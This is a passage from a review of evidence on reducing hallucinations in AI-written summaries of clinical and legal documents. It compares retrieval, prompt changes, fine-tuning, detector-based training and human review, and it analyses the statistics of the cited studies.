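3. The model does the same with a query, such as "What medicines does the patient take?", and the program ranks the chunks by their similarity to it. Many systems also count shared words.
4. The summariser receives the highest-ranked chunks instead of the whole record.

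The summariser still reads only text from the source, so the source normally supports any claim that the retrieved chunks support. The main danger is that retrieval misses an important passage. A question can serve as its own query, but a request for a summary doesn't say which facts matter, so someone has to write the queries in advance. If none of them finds the line about allergies in a medical record, the summary will probably omit the allergies, or the model may guess them.

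Retrieval can also search outside the source, using the same steps on a different collection, such as drug leaflets, research abstracts or related laws. The summariser receives the results along with the source, so it can add claims that are true but absent from the source. For example, if it receives the drug's leaflet along with the four-line note about metformin, it may add that long-term use can lower vitamin B12. An instruction to treat the leaflet as background may discourage this, but the leaflet still influences the probability of every word in the summary.

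Retrieved text can also make a misreading more likely, so its source matters. In the earlier example of a patient who takes metformin once a day, the model gave "twice" a probability of 58% and "once" 41% after reading the note. Suppose the search finds a leaflet describing twice-daily doses, which makes "twice" three times as likely relative to the other words. Its probability rises to about 80%. If the search instead finds a second entry in the patient's own record confirming the once-daily dose, and this makes "once" eight times as likely relative to the other words, the probability of "once" rises to about 85%. All of these numbers are invented for illustration.

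### Clinical trial summaries

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested outside retrieval on summaries of 200 clinical trials. (This is not the Williams who led the emergency department study.) The trials came from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov; 146 were on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on type 2 diabetes. Each source document was a structured record with seven fields, including the number of participants, the treatments and the results.

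Three models each wrote separate summaries of every trial for healthcare providers, patients and payers (who decide which treatments to fund). This produced 1,800 baseline summaries (200 trials × 3 audiences × 3 models). The prompt specified a length of 150 to 200 words and prohibited information from outside the record.

Williams then generated all 1,800 summaries again with retrieval, using a collection of 13,746 abstracts from the medical database PubMed, all of papers linked to trials in the registry. For each trial, a program ranked the abstracts by how close they were in meaning to the trial's title and brief summary. It gave extra weight to those that mentioned the trial's drug or disease according to the PubMed Knowledge Graph, a database of the drugs, diseases and genes named in abstracts. The ten highest-ranked abstracts went into the prompt. The graph stops at December 2020 and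 had entries for only 57% of the collection, so for many newer papers the ranking depended on closeness in meaning alone.

In both conditions, an NLI model compared every summary sentence with the trial record alone, so a claim that came only from a retrieved abstract should not have counted as supported.

| Model | Mean entailment without retrieval | Change in entailment | Change in contradiction |
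|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.160 | +0.0079 | −0.0100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.165 | +0.0147 | −0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.251 | +0.0141 | −0.0029 |

Across all summaries, mean entailment rose by 0.0125, and the "faithfulness score" (the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5) rose by 0.0130. Both changes had p-values below 0.0001, meaning that if retrieval made no difference, results at least this extreme would turn up in fewer than one experiment in 10,000.

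Even a tiny effect can produce a small p-value if the sample is big enough. If the change in entailment varied between summaries with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the average change across 1,800 pairs would be 0.1/√1800, or about 0.0024. A change of 0.0125 would then be more than five standard errors from zero. With 50 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.014, and the same change could easily be due to chance.

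A rise of 0.0130 in the faithfulness score means that about one more sentence in 77 passed the NLI model's test. For nine-sentence summaries, that is one extra sentence in every eight or nine summaries. The p-values are probably too low, because the nine summaries of each trial shared the same record and the same ten abstracts, so they were not independent.

The scoring is a more serious problem. One person rated 51 of the baseline summaries on six qualities, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). "Unsupported claims" had the lowest average, 1.55, so at least 45% of the summaries must have scored 1 on it. The rank correlation between the unsupported-claims ratings and mean entailment was −0.06, effectively zero. Entailment correlated weakly (0.30) with the six ratings combined.

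The measure that improved did not track unsupported claims, and nobody rated the summaries written with retrieval. The baseline summaries' average entailment score of about 0.19 suggests that the records support few of their sentences, yet the annotator gave those summaries 2.29 out of 3 for factual accuracy and 2.73 for their handling of statistics. The NLI model may therefore have given many correct sentences low scores. Its results are compatible with a slight reduction in unsupported claims, no change, or an increase.

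### Names from related laws

For legal summaries, Bendahman and colleagues used retrieval to encourage the kind of additions that experts make. They built a graph that links each document to its subject, to similar documents, and to the laws, organisations, places and people it names. For each document, a program followed up to three links and collected names that appear elsewhere in the collection but not in the document itself.

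Only 21% of the laws that the search returned for EU acts were ones the experts had added, and it found only 36% of the experts' additions that were in the collection. The researchers placed 20 of the retrieved names, chosen at random, in front of each document. They fine-tuned a summariser called LED on documents with similar lists, which mixed the experts' additions with other related names so that the model would learn to cope with irrelevant ones. They trained and ran a second copy of LED on the documents alone.

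| | EU acts, no names added | EU acts, names added | French documents, no names added | French documents, names added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' findable additions that the summary included | 19% | 30% | 9% | 10% |
| Names in the summary that matched such an addition | 4% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Names in the summary that the experts did not use | 73% | 68% | 94% | 81% |
| Names in the summary that were in the source | 24% | 34% | 12% | 36% |

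With retrieval, the summaries of EU acts contained more of the experts' additions. The French summaries contained almost no more of them, and these additions made up a smaller share of the names in the French summaries than without retrieval.

Bendahman and colleagues call the third row the rate of "non-factual hallucinations", but it counts every name missing from the experts' summary, even a law that the source mentions. Subtracting the names that appear in the source leaves those found in neither text. Their share fell from about 66% to 54% for EU acts and from roughly 86% to 50% for the French documents. This is a larger improvement than in the headline figures, although about half the names were still in neither text.

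It isn't clear that the retrieved names caused this improvement. ECC, an earlier training method that steers a model towards names in the source, uses no related documents, yet its rates in the third row were almost as low, at 70% and 82%. Training a model on documents with a list of names in front may simply teach it to copy names from its input more carefully. Even when the researchers gave LED exactly the names that the experts had added, the rates were 60% and 80%, so better searching would not have solved the problem.

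One summary, of EU regulation 2017/1938 on the security of gas supplies, shows both results. It named regulation 347/2013, a related law that the experts had also added, but it gave the gas regulation's own number as 2017/1939. No lawyers rated the summaries, so the study can't show whether readers would find the correct additions worth the remaining errors.

### Legal question answering

Most evidence about retrieval in law comes from question answering, where the user supplies a question and no document. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial research tools and GPT-4 on more than 200 legal questions. The commercial tools searched legal databases before answering. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support for a claim.

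Three legal research tools that use retrieval hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases, less often than GPT-4. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, since the products could also differ from GPT-4 in their models and prompts. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two.

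LexisNexis disputed the result. Its chief product officer said the company's own data suggested a much lower rate, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because the products have changed since the 2024 tests.

The errors still show how retrieval can fail. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. In another answer, it presented a rule from the case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, stated that courts still apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion restrictions. It cited three articles that all discuss the reversal of that standard, including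 one with "Overturning of Roe" in its title. The search had found the right information but the model misstated it, an error that can also occur when a model summarises a document.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined newer models in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for writing with retrieved text. They combined four language models with two search methods: BM25, which ranks passages by shared words, and E5, which ranks them by meaning. The systems answered 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 about Luxembourg's civil code. The table gives the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

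| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

Most of the faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim. The choice of search method mattered about as much as the choice of model. GPT-5 did better with BM25, and GPT-4 did better with E5.

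These rates are uncertain. Das and colleagues also report stricter rates that count only contradicted claims. For GPT-4 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict rate was 20.8%, higher than the 15.5% for all unsupported claims, which would be impossible if both rates used the same evidence and judgments. The rates also varied between question sets. GPT-5 with BM25, the best system for the civil code, had a rate of 8.3% on the first set and 33.8% on a second set of 142 questions written by a legal expert.

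Questions with a false premise were often the hardest in the expert's set. One example from the main set asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did.

The study had no condition without retrieval, so it shows how often these systems fail but not whether retrieval improved them. It compared their output with the facts of the world, but Magesh and colleagues point out that for summaries, comparing output with the input would matter more.

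### Drug information for prescription review

The clearest benefit comes from a study of prescription checking, which isn't summarisation either. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a fairly small Chinese model, on 213 prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital. The model checked each prescription for problems twice, once without and once with the relevant parts of the drugs' package inserts in the prompt. Pharmacists counted a statement as a hallucination if it contradicted a package insert or clinical guidance.

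The share of prescriptions whose review contained a hallucination fell from 19.7% (42 of 213) when the model worked from memory to 4.7% (10 of 213) when it was given the inserts. For 33 prescriptions, only the review from memory contained a hallucination, and for one, only the review with the inserts did. Because the model and the prescriptions were the same, this is strong evidence that the added text caused the reduction.

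The system looked up each drug by its code instead of searching for relevant passages, so it could confuse two similar drugs only if the code was wrong. All the drugs in the test were in its database. A summariser that searches thousands of abstracts may retrieve the wrong ones, or there may be no relevant ones to find.

Errors about doses and approved uses fell from 26 to two, while errors about drug interactions only halved, from 16 to eight. An approved dose appears in a single insert, but checking for an interaction requires combining information from several. Liu, Ding and colleagues suggest that the model may still guess when information on several drugs overlaps.

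### When the needed fact is missing

Outside retrieval may help most when the input lacks a fact that the model needs, which would explain these results. For example, a prescription states the dose but not the manufacturer's recommended range. Without the package insert, the model has to rely on its training data for that range. When a model summarises a single document, almost everything it needs is already in the prompt.

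| Study and task | Needed facts already in the input? | Result with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Ding and colleagues, prescription review | Mostly not | 42 prescriptions with hallucinations became 10 |
| Magesh and colleagues, legal questions | No | Fewer hallucinations than GPT-4, but still 17% to 33% |
| Bendahman and colleagues, experts' additions to legal summaries | No | Share included rose from 19% to 30% (EU) and from 9% to 10% (French) |
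| Williams, clinical trial summaries | Mostly yes | Entailment rose by 0.0125 |

The largest and smallest effects fit the explanation, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. They used different models, measures and retrieval methods, and an exact lookup is more reliable than a search. The French legal summaries also show that when the model lacks a fact, retrieval helps only if it finds that fact and the model uses it.

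None of these studies tested this explanation directly, by giving one summariser the same documents with and without certain facts and measuring how much retrieval helps in each case. Still, the explanation fits how the errors arise. If a model writes "twice a day" when the note has "once a day", a research abstract won't supply any missing information. But a summariser that is supposed to list an EU act's later amendments needs a source besides the act itself.

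### Searching a long record or reading all of it

Some current models can read an entire patient record, so hospitals can supply either the whole record or selected passages. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) compared these options, again with question answering. Four small models answered 1,000 questions about 100 artificial patient histories, which averaged about 35,000 tokens and were based on real hospital records. Of these questions, 286 had a premise that the history did not support. A separate model judged the answers.

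On average, the models answered 44.8% of the answerable questions correctly when given the whole history, and 63.1% when given up to 7,000 tokens of retrieved passages and extracted facts. They rejected 14.8% of the false premises with the whole history and 30.9% with retrieval.

These averages exaggerate the advantage of retrieval. One model, Mistral 7B, returned a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when it had the whole history, and the researchers counted the failures as wrong answers. Mistral and Qwen could also read only about 32,000 tokens, less than the average history, so they often received a shortened version. Llama 3.2 and GLM-4 had room for every history. Their averages look different:

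| Llama 3.2 and GLM-4 | Whole history | Latest sessions only | Retrieved passages and facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 58% | 40% | 60% |
| False premises rejected | 13% | 27% | 28% |

For these two models, retrieval barely improved answers to ordinary questions but doubled how often they rejected false premises. But giving them only the latest sessions, without searching for relevant passages, worked almost as well on false premises. The benefit may therefore come from a shorter prompt, or from the models being more likely to answer that something can't be found when they have less text to process.

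This finding is somewhat relevant to summaries, because a template with a heading for follow-up appointments resembles a question with a false premise when the record mentions no appointment. A shorter input might make a summariser more likely to leave the section empty, but it could also omit an appointment that was in the record. The models in this comparison were small, and nobody has shown that larger ones behave the same way on this test.

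In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval on real hospital records with older Qwen models. Their system searched by both shared words and meaning, reranked the results and put the chosen chunks in date order. The models did better overall with retrieved chunks than with the full record, but worse on questions that required reasoning across time. That is a serious weakness for a discharge summary, which has to explain how a patient's condition and treatment changed during the stay.

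The models did not write summaries in either comparison. *CLI-RAG* (2025) describes a system that uses retrieval to write progress notes from patients' records. It reports that these notes align closely with clinicians' notes, but alignment doesn't measure how many claims are unsupported. For court judgments, the nearest evidence is Deroy and colleagues' comparison of chunk sizes, which tentatively favours giving the model as much of a judgment as it can read.

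## Do changes to training or prompts work better than an add-on?

A new prompt costs almost nothing to run once someone has written and tested it. Further training costs more at the start, but the trained model then writes each summary in a single pass, while a checker adds a step to every summary. An add-on is therefore worth its cost only if it reduces hallucination more than these simpler changes to the summariser.

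### Asking for no hallucinations

Deroy and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling the model to write complete sentences and avoid "hallucinations and inconsistencies". For ChatGPT's summaries of Indian judgments, the average SummaC score rose from 0.573 to 0.600, and the share of names in the summaries that also appear in the judgment rose from 90.1% to 91.7%.

The summaries also lost content. The average number of named entities per summary fell from 16.5 to 13.9. Together, these figures imply that genuine names fell from about 14.9 to 12.7 per summary, while names absent from the judgment fell from about 1.6 to 1.2. The instruction therefore removed more than four genuine names for every invented one. ROUGE-2 overlap with the experts' summaries fell from 0.186 to 0.128.

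Even the small gain in SummaC may not come from the warning. Deroy and colleagues print only one ChatGPT version of the new prompt, and it also words the request differently, beginning "Your task is to summarize the following document". That wording scored 0.608 on Indian judgments without any mention of hallucinations. If the researchers also used it in the new prompt for Indian judgments, the warning slightly lowered the score. In their results for UK judgments, all eight overlap scores for the new ChatGPT prompt are identical to those for a Davinci prompt on Indian judgments, which looks like a copying error.

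On the same models, the warning scored about the same as the add-on that swaps unmatched names and numbers for similar ones from the judgment. Their SummaC scores never differed by more than 0.005 across three models and both countries. The warning made the summaries lose content, and the swap could insert the wrong name. The version of ChatGPT that was given longer chunks of each Indian judgment scored 0.633 without the warning or the swap, higher than ordinary ChatGPT scored with either one.

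### Restructuring the prompt

Asgari and colleagues had doctors count the errors after each change to their prompts for clinical notes. In an early prompt, they told GPT-4 that every decision was "life or death" and banned anything not mentioned in the transcript. In a later one, they kept the ban, dropped the life-or-death line, and added a SOAP template and detailed rules, such as recording important symptoms the patient denied and listing every medicine with its dose and frequency. They also let the model mark a problem's status as "unknown".

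| Errors in 25 notes | Early prompt | Restructured prompt | Early prompt's notes compared with listing facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 4 became 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 24 became 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 114 became 188 |

The fall from four major hallucinations to one is weak evidence. If the two prompts were equally good, five errors would split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. The fall in major omissions, from 24 to 10, is stronger evidence. If the prompts were equally good and omissions were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 40 times.

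In another series of experiments, GPT-4 filled in a form with set fields for each of the patient's problems. Over four versions of the prompt, major omissions fell from 61 to none and minor ones from 130 to 54, while hallucinations went from four to three. Better prompts seem to have helped mainly by reducing omissions, which few checkers try to do.

Asgari and colleagues repeatedly refined their prompts on the same small set of mock consultations they used for scoring, so the best prompts would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

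### Listing facts first, or revising afterwards

The last column of the table shows the results when GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Minor hallucinations also rose, from 5 to 29. Asgari and colleagues considered the increase too large for the method to be useful and did not develop it further.

They don't establish the cause, but facts may have lost their context when the model separated them from the conversation. "Chest pain" means something different if the patient denied it or a relative had it, and the second step could not recover that context from the list. Detectors that split summaries into claims sometimes drop a claim's conditions in the same way.

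Two other experiments added a revision step, in which a second call to the model reviewed the finished note. One applied it to the last version of the structured form and also introduced an "unknown" option. The other gave the model deliberately bad notes to repair. The article does not discuss the error counts for either experiment, but it names the two set-ups with the fewest hallucinations and omissions. Neither had a revision step, so by the company's own ranking, revision did not improve on the structured form. With only three hallucinations left in 25 notes, the revision step had few to remove and could introduce errors into text that was already correct.

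### Selecting passages before writing

An extract-then-write pipeline also has two steps, but the first copies whole sentences from the source and the second has the model rewrite only those. The model then has fewer similar names and numbers to confuse, and a long judgment becomes short enough to process in one pass. But a fact left out in the first step cannot appear in the summary unless the model guesses it.

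For the first step, Deroy and colleagues used CaseSummarizer, a program that ranks sentences by how distinctive their words are, with adjustments for dates, names and closeness to a section heading. They gave up to 1,500 words of its output to the language model.

| ChatGPT's summaries | Indian, direct | Indian, after selection | UK, direct | UK, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC score | 0.573 | 0.635 | 0.570 | 0.630 |
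| Names that occur in the judgment | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Experts' word pairs included | 17.7% | 13.4% | 16.0% | 8.6% |

SummaC also rose for GPT-4 and Llama 2 but fell slightly for Davinci. For UK judgments, the share of names in the summaries that also occur in the source fell for all four models, perhaps because the selected sentences often referred to "the appellant" without saying who that was. Overlap with the experts' summaries fell most for the UK, where 1,500 words is about a tenth of an average judgment, compared with about a third for India.

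The medical evidence is thinner. In *A Modular Hybrid Transformer Framework for Trustworthy Radiology Report Summarization*, Pourgholamali, Patti and Aliberti (2026) built a pipeline for chest X-ray reports that selects sentences from the findings, filters them for clinically relevant terms and has a fine-tuned model write the impression. They conclude that this reduces hallucinations, but they tested it only against a program that copies sentences, using only ROUGE and BERTScore. These metrics measure overlap with a radiologist's impression, so the pipeline's higher scores are weak evidence that it makes fewer unsupported claims.

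In their own example, the findings list increased markings in both lungs, "no definite consolidation" and blunted angles at the base of the lungs that may represent a trace of fluid. The pipeline's impression describes the possible fluid as bilateral and rules out consolidation without the word "definite". The plural "angles" may justify "bilateral", but omitting "definite" makes the report sound more certain than the radiologist was.

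*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* uses a more selective first step for patients with heart failure. The system searches the record for answers to a fixed set of questions about the disease, then writes the summary from those answers. The pilot study examined how well physicians could review records with these summaries, which is a different outcome from the number of unsupported claims.

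### Fine-tuning that helped and fine-tuning that harmed

LegLED and a similar model, LegPegasus, had learned to summarise from US documents. Deroy and colleagues fine-tuned both on 7,030 Indian judgments with their headnotes (short summaries by legal experts), and fine-tuned separate copies on 693 UK judgments with the court's official press summaries. After fine-tuning, the US courts that LegLED used to invent no longer appeared in its summaries.

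| Before and after fine-tuning | SummaC score | Names that occur in the judgment | Numbers that occur in the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegLED, Indian | 0.656 to 0.855 | 71.9% to 82.7% | 81.9% to 97.6% |
| LegLED, UK | 0.628 to 0.835 | 87.4% to 88.2% | 91.4% to 98.9% |
| LegPegasus, Indian | 0.633 to 0.736 | 84.2% to 85.4% | 94.8% to 99.5% |
| LegPegasus, UK | 0.649 to 0.708 | 90.7%, unchanged | 95.9% to 99.2% |

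These SummaC gains are much larger than those from any prompt or swap. But in the study by Seethakantha and colleagues, fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries nearly doubled the errors, from 29 to 57. Three differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

LegLED was badly suited to Indian cases, so fine-tuning could improve it a lot. Even after fine-tuning, only 82.7% of the names in its summaries occurred in the judgment, compared with 90.1% for ChatGPT, which the researchers had not trained on legal text. Seethakantha and colleagues started with Llama 3.1, a general model that already followed instructions well and had fewer faults to correct.

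The reference summaries probably differed in faithfulness too. A headnote summarises the judgment itself, whereas a doctor writing discharge instructions adds things they know from treating the patient. Nobody counted unsupported claims in the headnotes, so this difference is an assumption. But human summaries can contain many such claims. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a panel of LLMs judged that the title and abstract did not support 40.6% of the facts in human-written plain-language summaries of cancer research. The rate for AI-written scientific summaries of other papers was 9.6%. A model fine-tuned on those human summaries would learn to add context that it doesn't have. Hegselmann and colleagues' experiment with cleaned training summaries supports this explanation.

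Clinicians counted the errors in the medical study, while the legal results come from automatic scores, which are higher for summaries that copy the source's wording. Law students who rated summaries of 25 Indian judgments for Deroy and colleagues ranked the systems differently. They gave the long-input ChatGPT an average of 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy and the fine-tuned LegLED 3.85, although LegLED had the higher SummaC score (0.855 against 0.633). CaseSummarizer, which only copies sentences and so gets a perfect automatic score, received 3.64 from the students. They did not rate LegLED before its fine-tuning on Indian cases, so no human ratings measure how much the training helped.

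The first two differences probably matter most, since LegLED's invented courts were real errors. A study could settle the question by fine-tuning one model on faithful and unfaithful references in both fields and having people count the errors. Even fine-tuning on the exact task doesn't guarantee accuracy. The models that Eminovic and colleagues trained on 1,900 stroke reports still hallucinated in about a quarter of their summaries, and one summary described a brain artery that the findings didn't mention.

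### More legal reading before fine-tuning

A developer can also continue a model's pretraining on specialist text, a step that needs no reference summaries. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* tested this with two small models, T5 and Gemma 2, on a set of Indian judgments with summaries by legal practitioners. The researchers first trained each model on about 27,000 Indian judgments and statutes, T5 to fill in missing words and Gemma 2 to predict the next word. They then fine-tuned both on judgments with summaries and compared them with copies that were only fine-tuned.

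| | SummaC score (out of 100) | Names that occur in the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned only | 67.9 | 65.3% |
| T5, legal pretraining first | 81.8 | 83.8% |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned only | 64.8 | 47.0% |
| Gemma 2, legal pretraining first | 66.9 | 48.3% |
| GPT-4, prompt only, 50 judgments | 69.2 | 76.4% |

Legal pretraining helped T5 a great deal and Gemma very little. With fine-tuning alone, T5 sometimes invented courts, including a "Supreme Court of Bombay", and the researchers report that legal pretraining reduced such errors. The reason for the difference is unclear because the two models were trained on different tasks and T5 processed judgments in much shorter chunks. Pretraining T5 on 68,000 documents instead of 27,000 did not improve its overlap scores, so more text is unlikely to help Gemma.

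A law graduate with two years of professional experience rated ten of Gemma's English summaries from each version, without knowing which version had produced them. Legal pretraining raised the average score for factual consistency from 3.5 to 4.0 out of 5, and for coverage of important information from 3.0 to 4.5. The graduate did not rate T5's summaries, so no human rating confirms the largest gain in automatic scores.

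The extra pretraining took about 18 hours on one graphics processor for each model, and fine-tuning took another 8 to 12. A legal publisher could afford this, but the models have 770 million and two billion parameters, far fewer than a leading LLM.

### Using a detector to train the summariser

A detector can also choose training examples. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, had Llama 3.1 8B write eight summaries from the same part of a patient's record. A medical model of about the same size labelled every claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. Leaving aside penalties for repetition and stock phrases, each summary's score was

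*A* − 3*B* − 0.5*C* + 0.25 × min(*n*, 12)

where *A*, *B* and *C* are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims, and *n* is their total. The researchers paired a high-scoring summary with a low-scoring one, provided that the two differed by no more than six claims. This stopped a summary from winning just because it was short. They then trained Llama on 1,513 such pairs with direct preference optimisation, the method that Seethakantha and colleagues used to cut errors from 29 to 15.

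On new patients, the share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% according to the detector that had chosen the pairs, and from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result, a reduction of almost half, is more believable because GPT-4o had no part in the training. In 100 blind comparisons for faithfulness, two researchers with expertise in the field preferred the trained model's summary 56 times and the original model's 18 times. These results give little evidence about additions, which the scoring formula penalised one-sixth as heavily as contradictions.

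Fine-tuning on only the high-scoring summaries did not help. During development, the detector found contradictions in 11.8% of the fine-tuned model's claims, compared with 10.4% for the original model. The improvement seems to have required training on the contrast between good and bad summaries.

The detector was poor. Its most confident contradiction flags were right 29% of the time and caught 18% of contradictions. Suppose an add-on used those flags with a rewriter as good as the one in Masimov and colleagues' study, which repaired 64% of real errors and damaged 20% of correct claims flagged by mistake. If 80 of 1,000 claims were contradictions, the add-on would repair about nine errors and introduce about seven, leaving 78. The same kind of signal worked much better in training because training compared whole summaries, where some of the detector's mistakes cancel out, while an add-on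 acts on each flag separately.

### Comparing the options

| Change | Effect on unsupported claims | Omissions | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restructured prompt | Major hallucinations, 4 to 1 | Major omissions, 24 to 10 | A longer prompt and time to test it | Doctors' counts, 25 notes (Asgari and colleagues) |
| Warning in the prompt | SummaC, 0.573 to 0.600 | Names per summary, 16.5 to 13.9 | Almost none | Automatic scores (Deroy and colleagues) |
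| Listing facts first | Major hallucinations, 4 to 25 | Major omissions, 24 to 47 | An extra model call | Doctors' counts, 25 notes (Asgari and colleagues) |
| Selecting sentences first | SummaC, 0.573 to 0.635 | Experts' word pairs, 17.7% to 13.4% | A simple extra program | Automatic scores (Deroy and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning on expert summaries | SummaC, 0.656 to 0.855, but errors 29 to 57 in medicine | Not counted | Hundreds or thousands of references, plus training | Automatic scores in law, clinicians' counts in medicine |
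| Legal pretraining | SummaC, 68 to 82 for T5 and 65 to 67 for Gemma 2 | Coverage rating up for Gemma 2 | About 18 hours on one processor | Automatic scores, one expert on ten judgments |
| Training on detector-chosen pairs | Contradicted claims, 11.6% to 6.4% | Similar number of claims required in each training pair | Thousands of drafts to check, then no extra step | Separate LLM judge and blind comparisons (Liu, Ni and colleagues) |
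| Add-on: detector and rewriter | Errors, 29 to 22 | Not counted | Several model calls per summary | Clinicians' counts, probably 20 summaries (Seethakantha and colleagues) |
| Add-on: swapping names and numbers | SummaC, 0.573 to 0.605 | Not counted | A simple extra program | Automatic scores (Deroy and colleagues) |

Only Seethakantha and colleagues compared training with a rewriting add-on on the same medical task and had clinicians count the errors. Training left 15 errors and the add-on left 22. That favours training, but with so few summaries the difference could easily be chance. A hospital that can't train its own model would do better to start by changing the prompt, because that costs least and the doctors' counts suggest it can also reduce omissions.

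None of these studies compares a carefully restructured prompt with a detector and rewriter on the same documents, with people counting both unsupported claims and omissions. They also don't compare retrieval with a better prompt or further training. In law, nobody has counted unsupported claims before and after any of the changes in the table.

It is also unclear whether the gains from different methods add up. *Accurate discharge summary generation using fine tuned large language models* tested fine-tuning and a prompt that makes the model evaluate its own draft, and describes their benefits as complementary and additive. But this conclusion is about the overall quality of discharge summaries, and a checker has less to fix when the summaries are already better.

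## Do warnings and source links help human reviewers catch errors?

A clinician or lawyer usually has to approve a machine-written summary before anyone relies on it, so an add-on can leave the text unchanged and help that person decide where to look for errors. One design flags claims that a detector rates as likely to be wrong, for example by highlighting a metformin dose of 850 mg in red. The other links each claim to its passage in the source, so a doctor can click on the dose and see that the original note lists 500 mg.

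Warnings show the reader which claims to check first, but a poor detector will miss errors and waste the reader's time on false alarms. Source links leave the reader to choose what to check, and a program can link a claim to the wrong passage. Neither reveals omissions unless the tool also marks important parts of the source that the summary leaves out.

### What reviewers have to catch

Audits of AI scribes show how many errors reach the person who signs the note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations came from research collections or from the researchers, and none involved a real patient. Language models proposed thousands of possible errors, and two models tried to refute each of the important ones. At least one of these survived in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on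 the team confirmed 20 of 21 surviving errors, and an outside clinician confirmed 12 of 12.

Many of the errors concerned allergies, medicines or invented details of the patient's identity. Two scribes also documented physical examinations for telephone consultations. On one call, the clinician said an examination was impossible, but the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

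These rates include omissions and depend heavily on the standard of review. When Fox and colleagues rechecked a fifth of the notes with a more lenient standard for accepting proposed errors, the share accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of those notes found to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Fox works at the company Composo, but none of the three scribes is the researchers' own product.

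*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors judged AI drafts of notes from their own visits. The doctors found hallucinations in 11.5% of 356 drafts and omissions in 18%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin.

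Other evaluations also favour human authors, though they measured different things. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that AI scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. A 2025 study of five scribes, described in Federal Practitioner, found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI-written summaries and 95.5% of the physicians', although the two kinds scored similarly for correctness.

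Fox and colleagues also list tests that vendors ran on their own products. In one, hallucinations appeared in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. Another vendor compared the notes from 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, but clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%. The automated reviewer may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have missed errors.

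Law has less evidence of this kind. The closest equivalent is Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools, which did not involve summaries.

### What reviewers miss

Trained readers miss errors even when their task is to find them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 radiology reports, while attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, residents caught only about half the errors, and more experienced radiologists caught between 69% and 94%. Someone signing a summary at the end of a shift is not specifically looking for errors, and may also have to search a long record to check a claim.

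Human review can still remove a lot of errors. It cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. But those errors may be easier to catch than a language model's, because speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, while a wrong dose in a language model's summary reads as smoothly as the right one.

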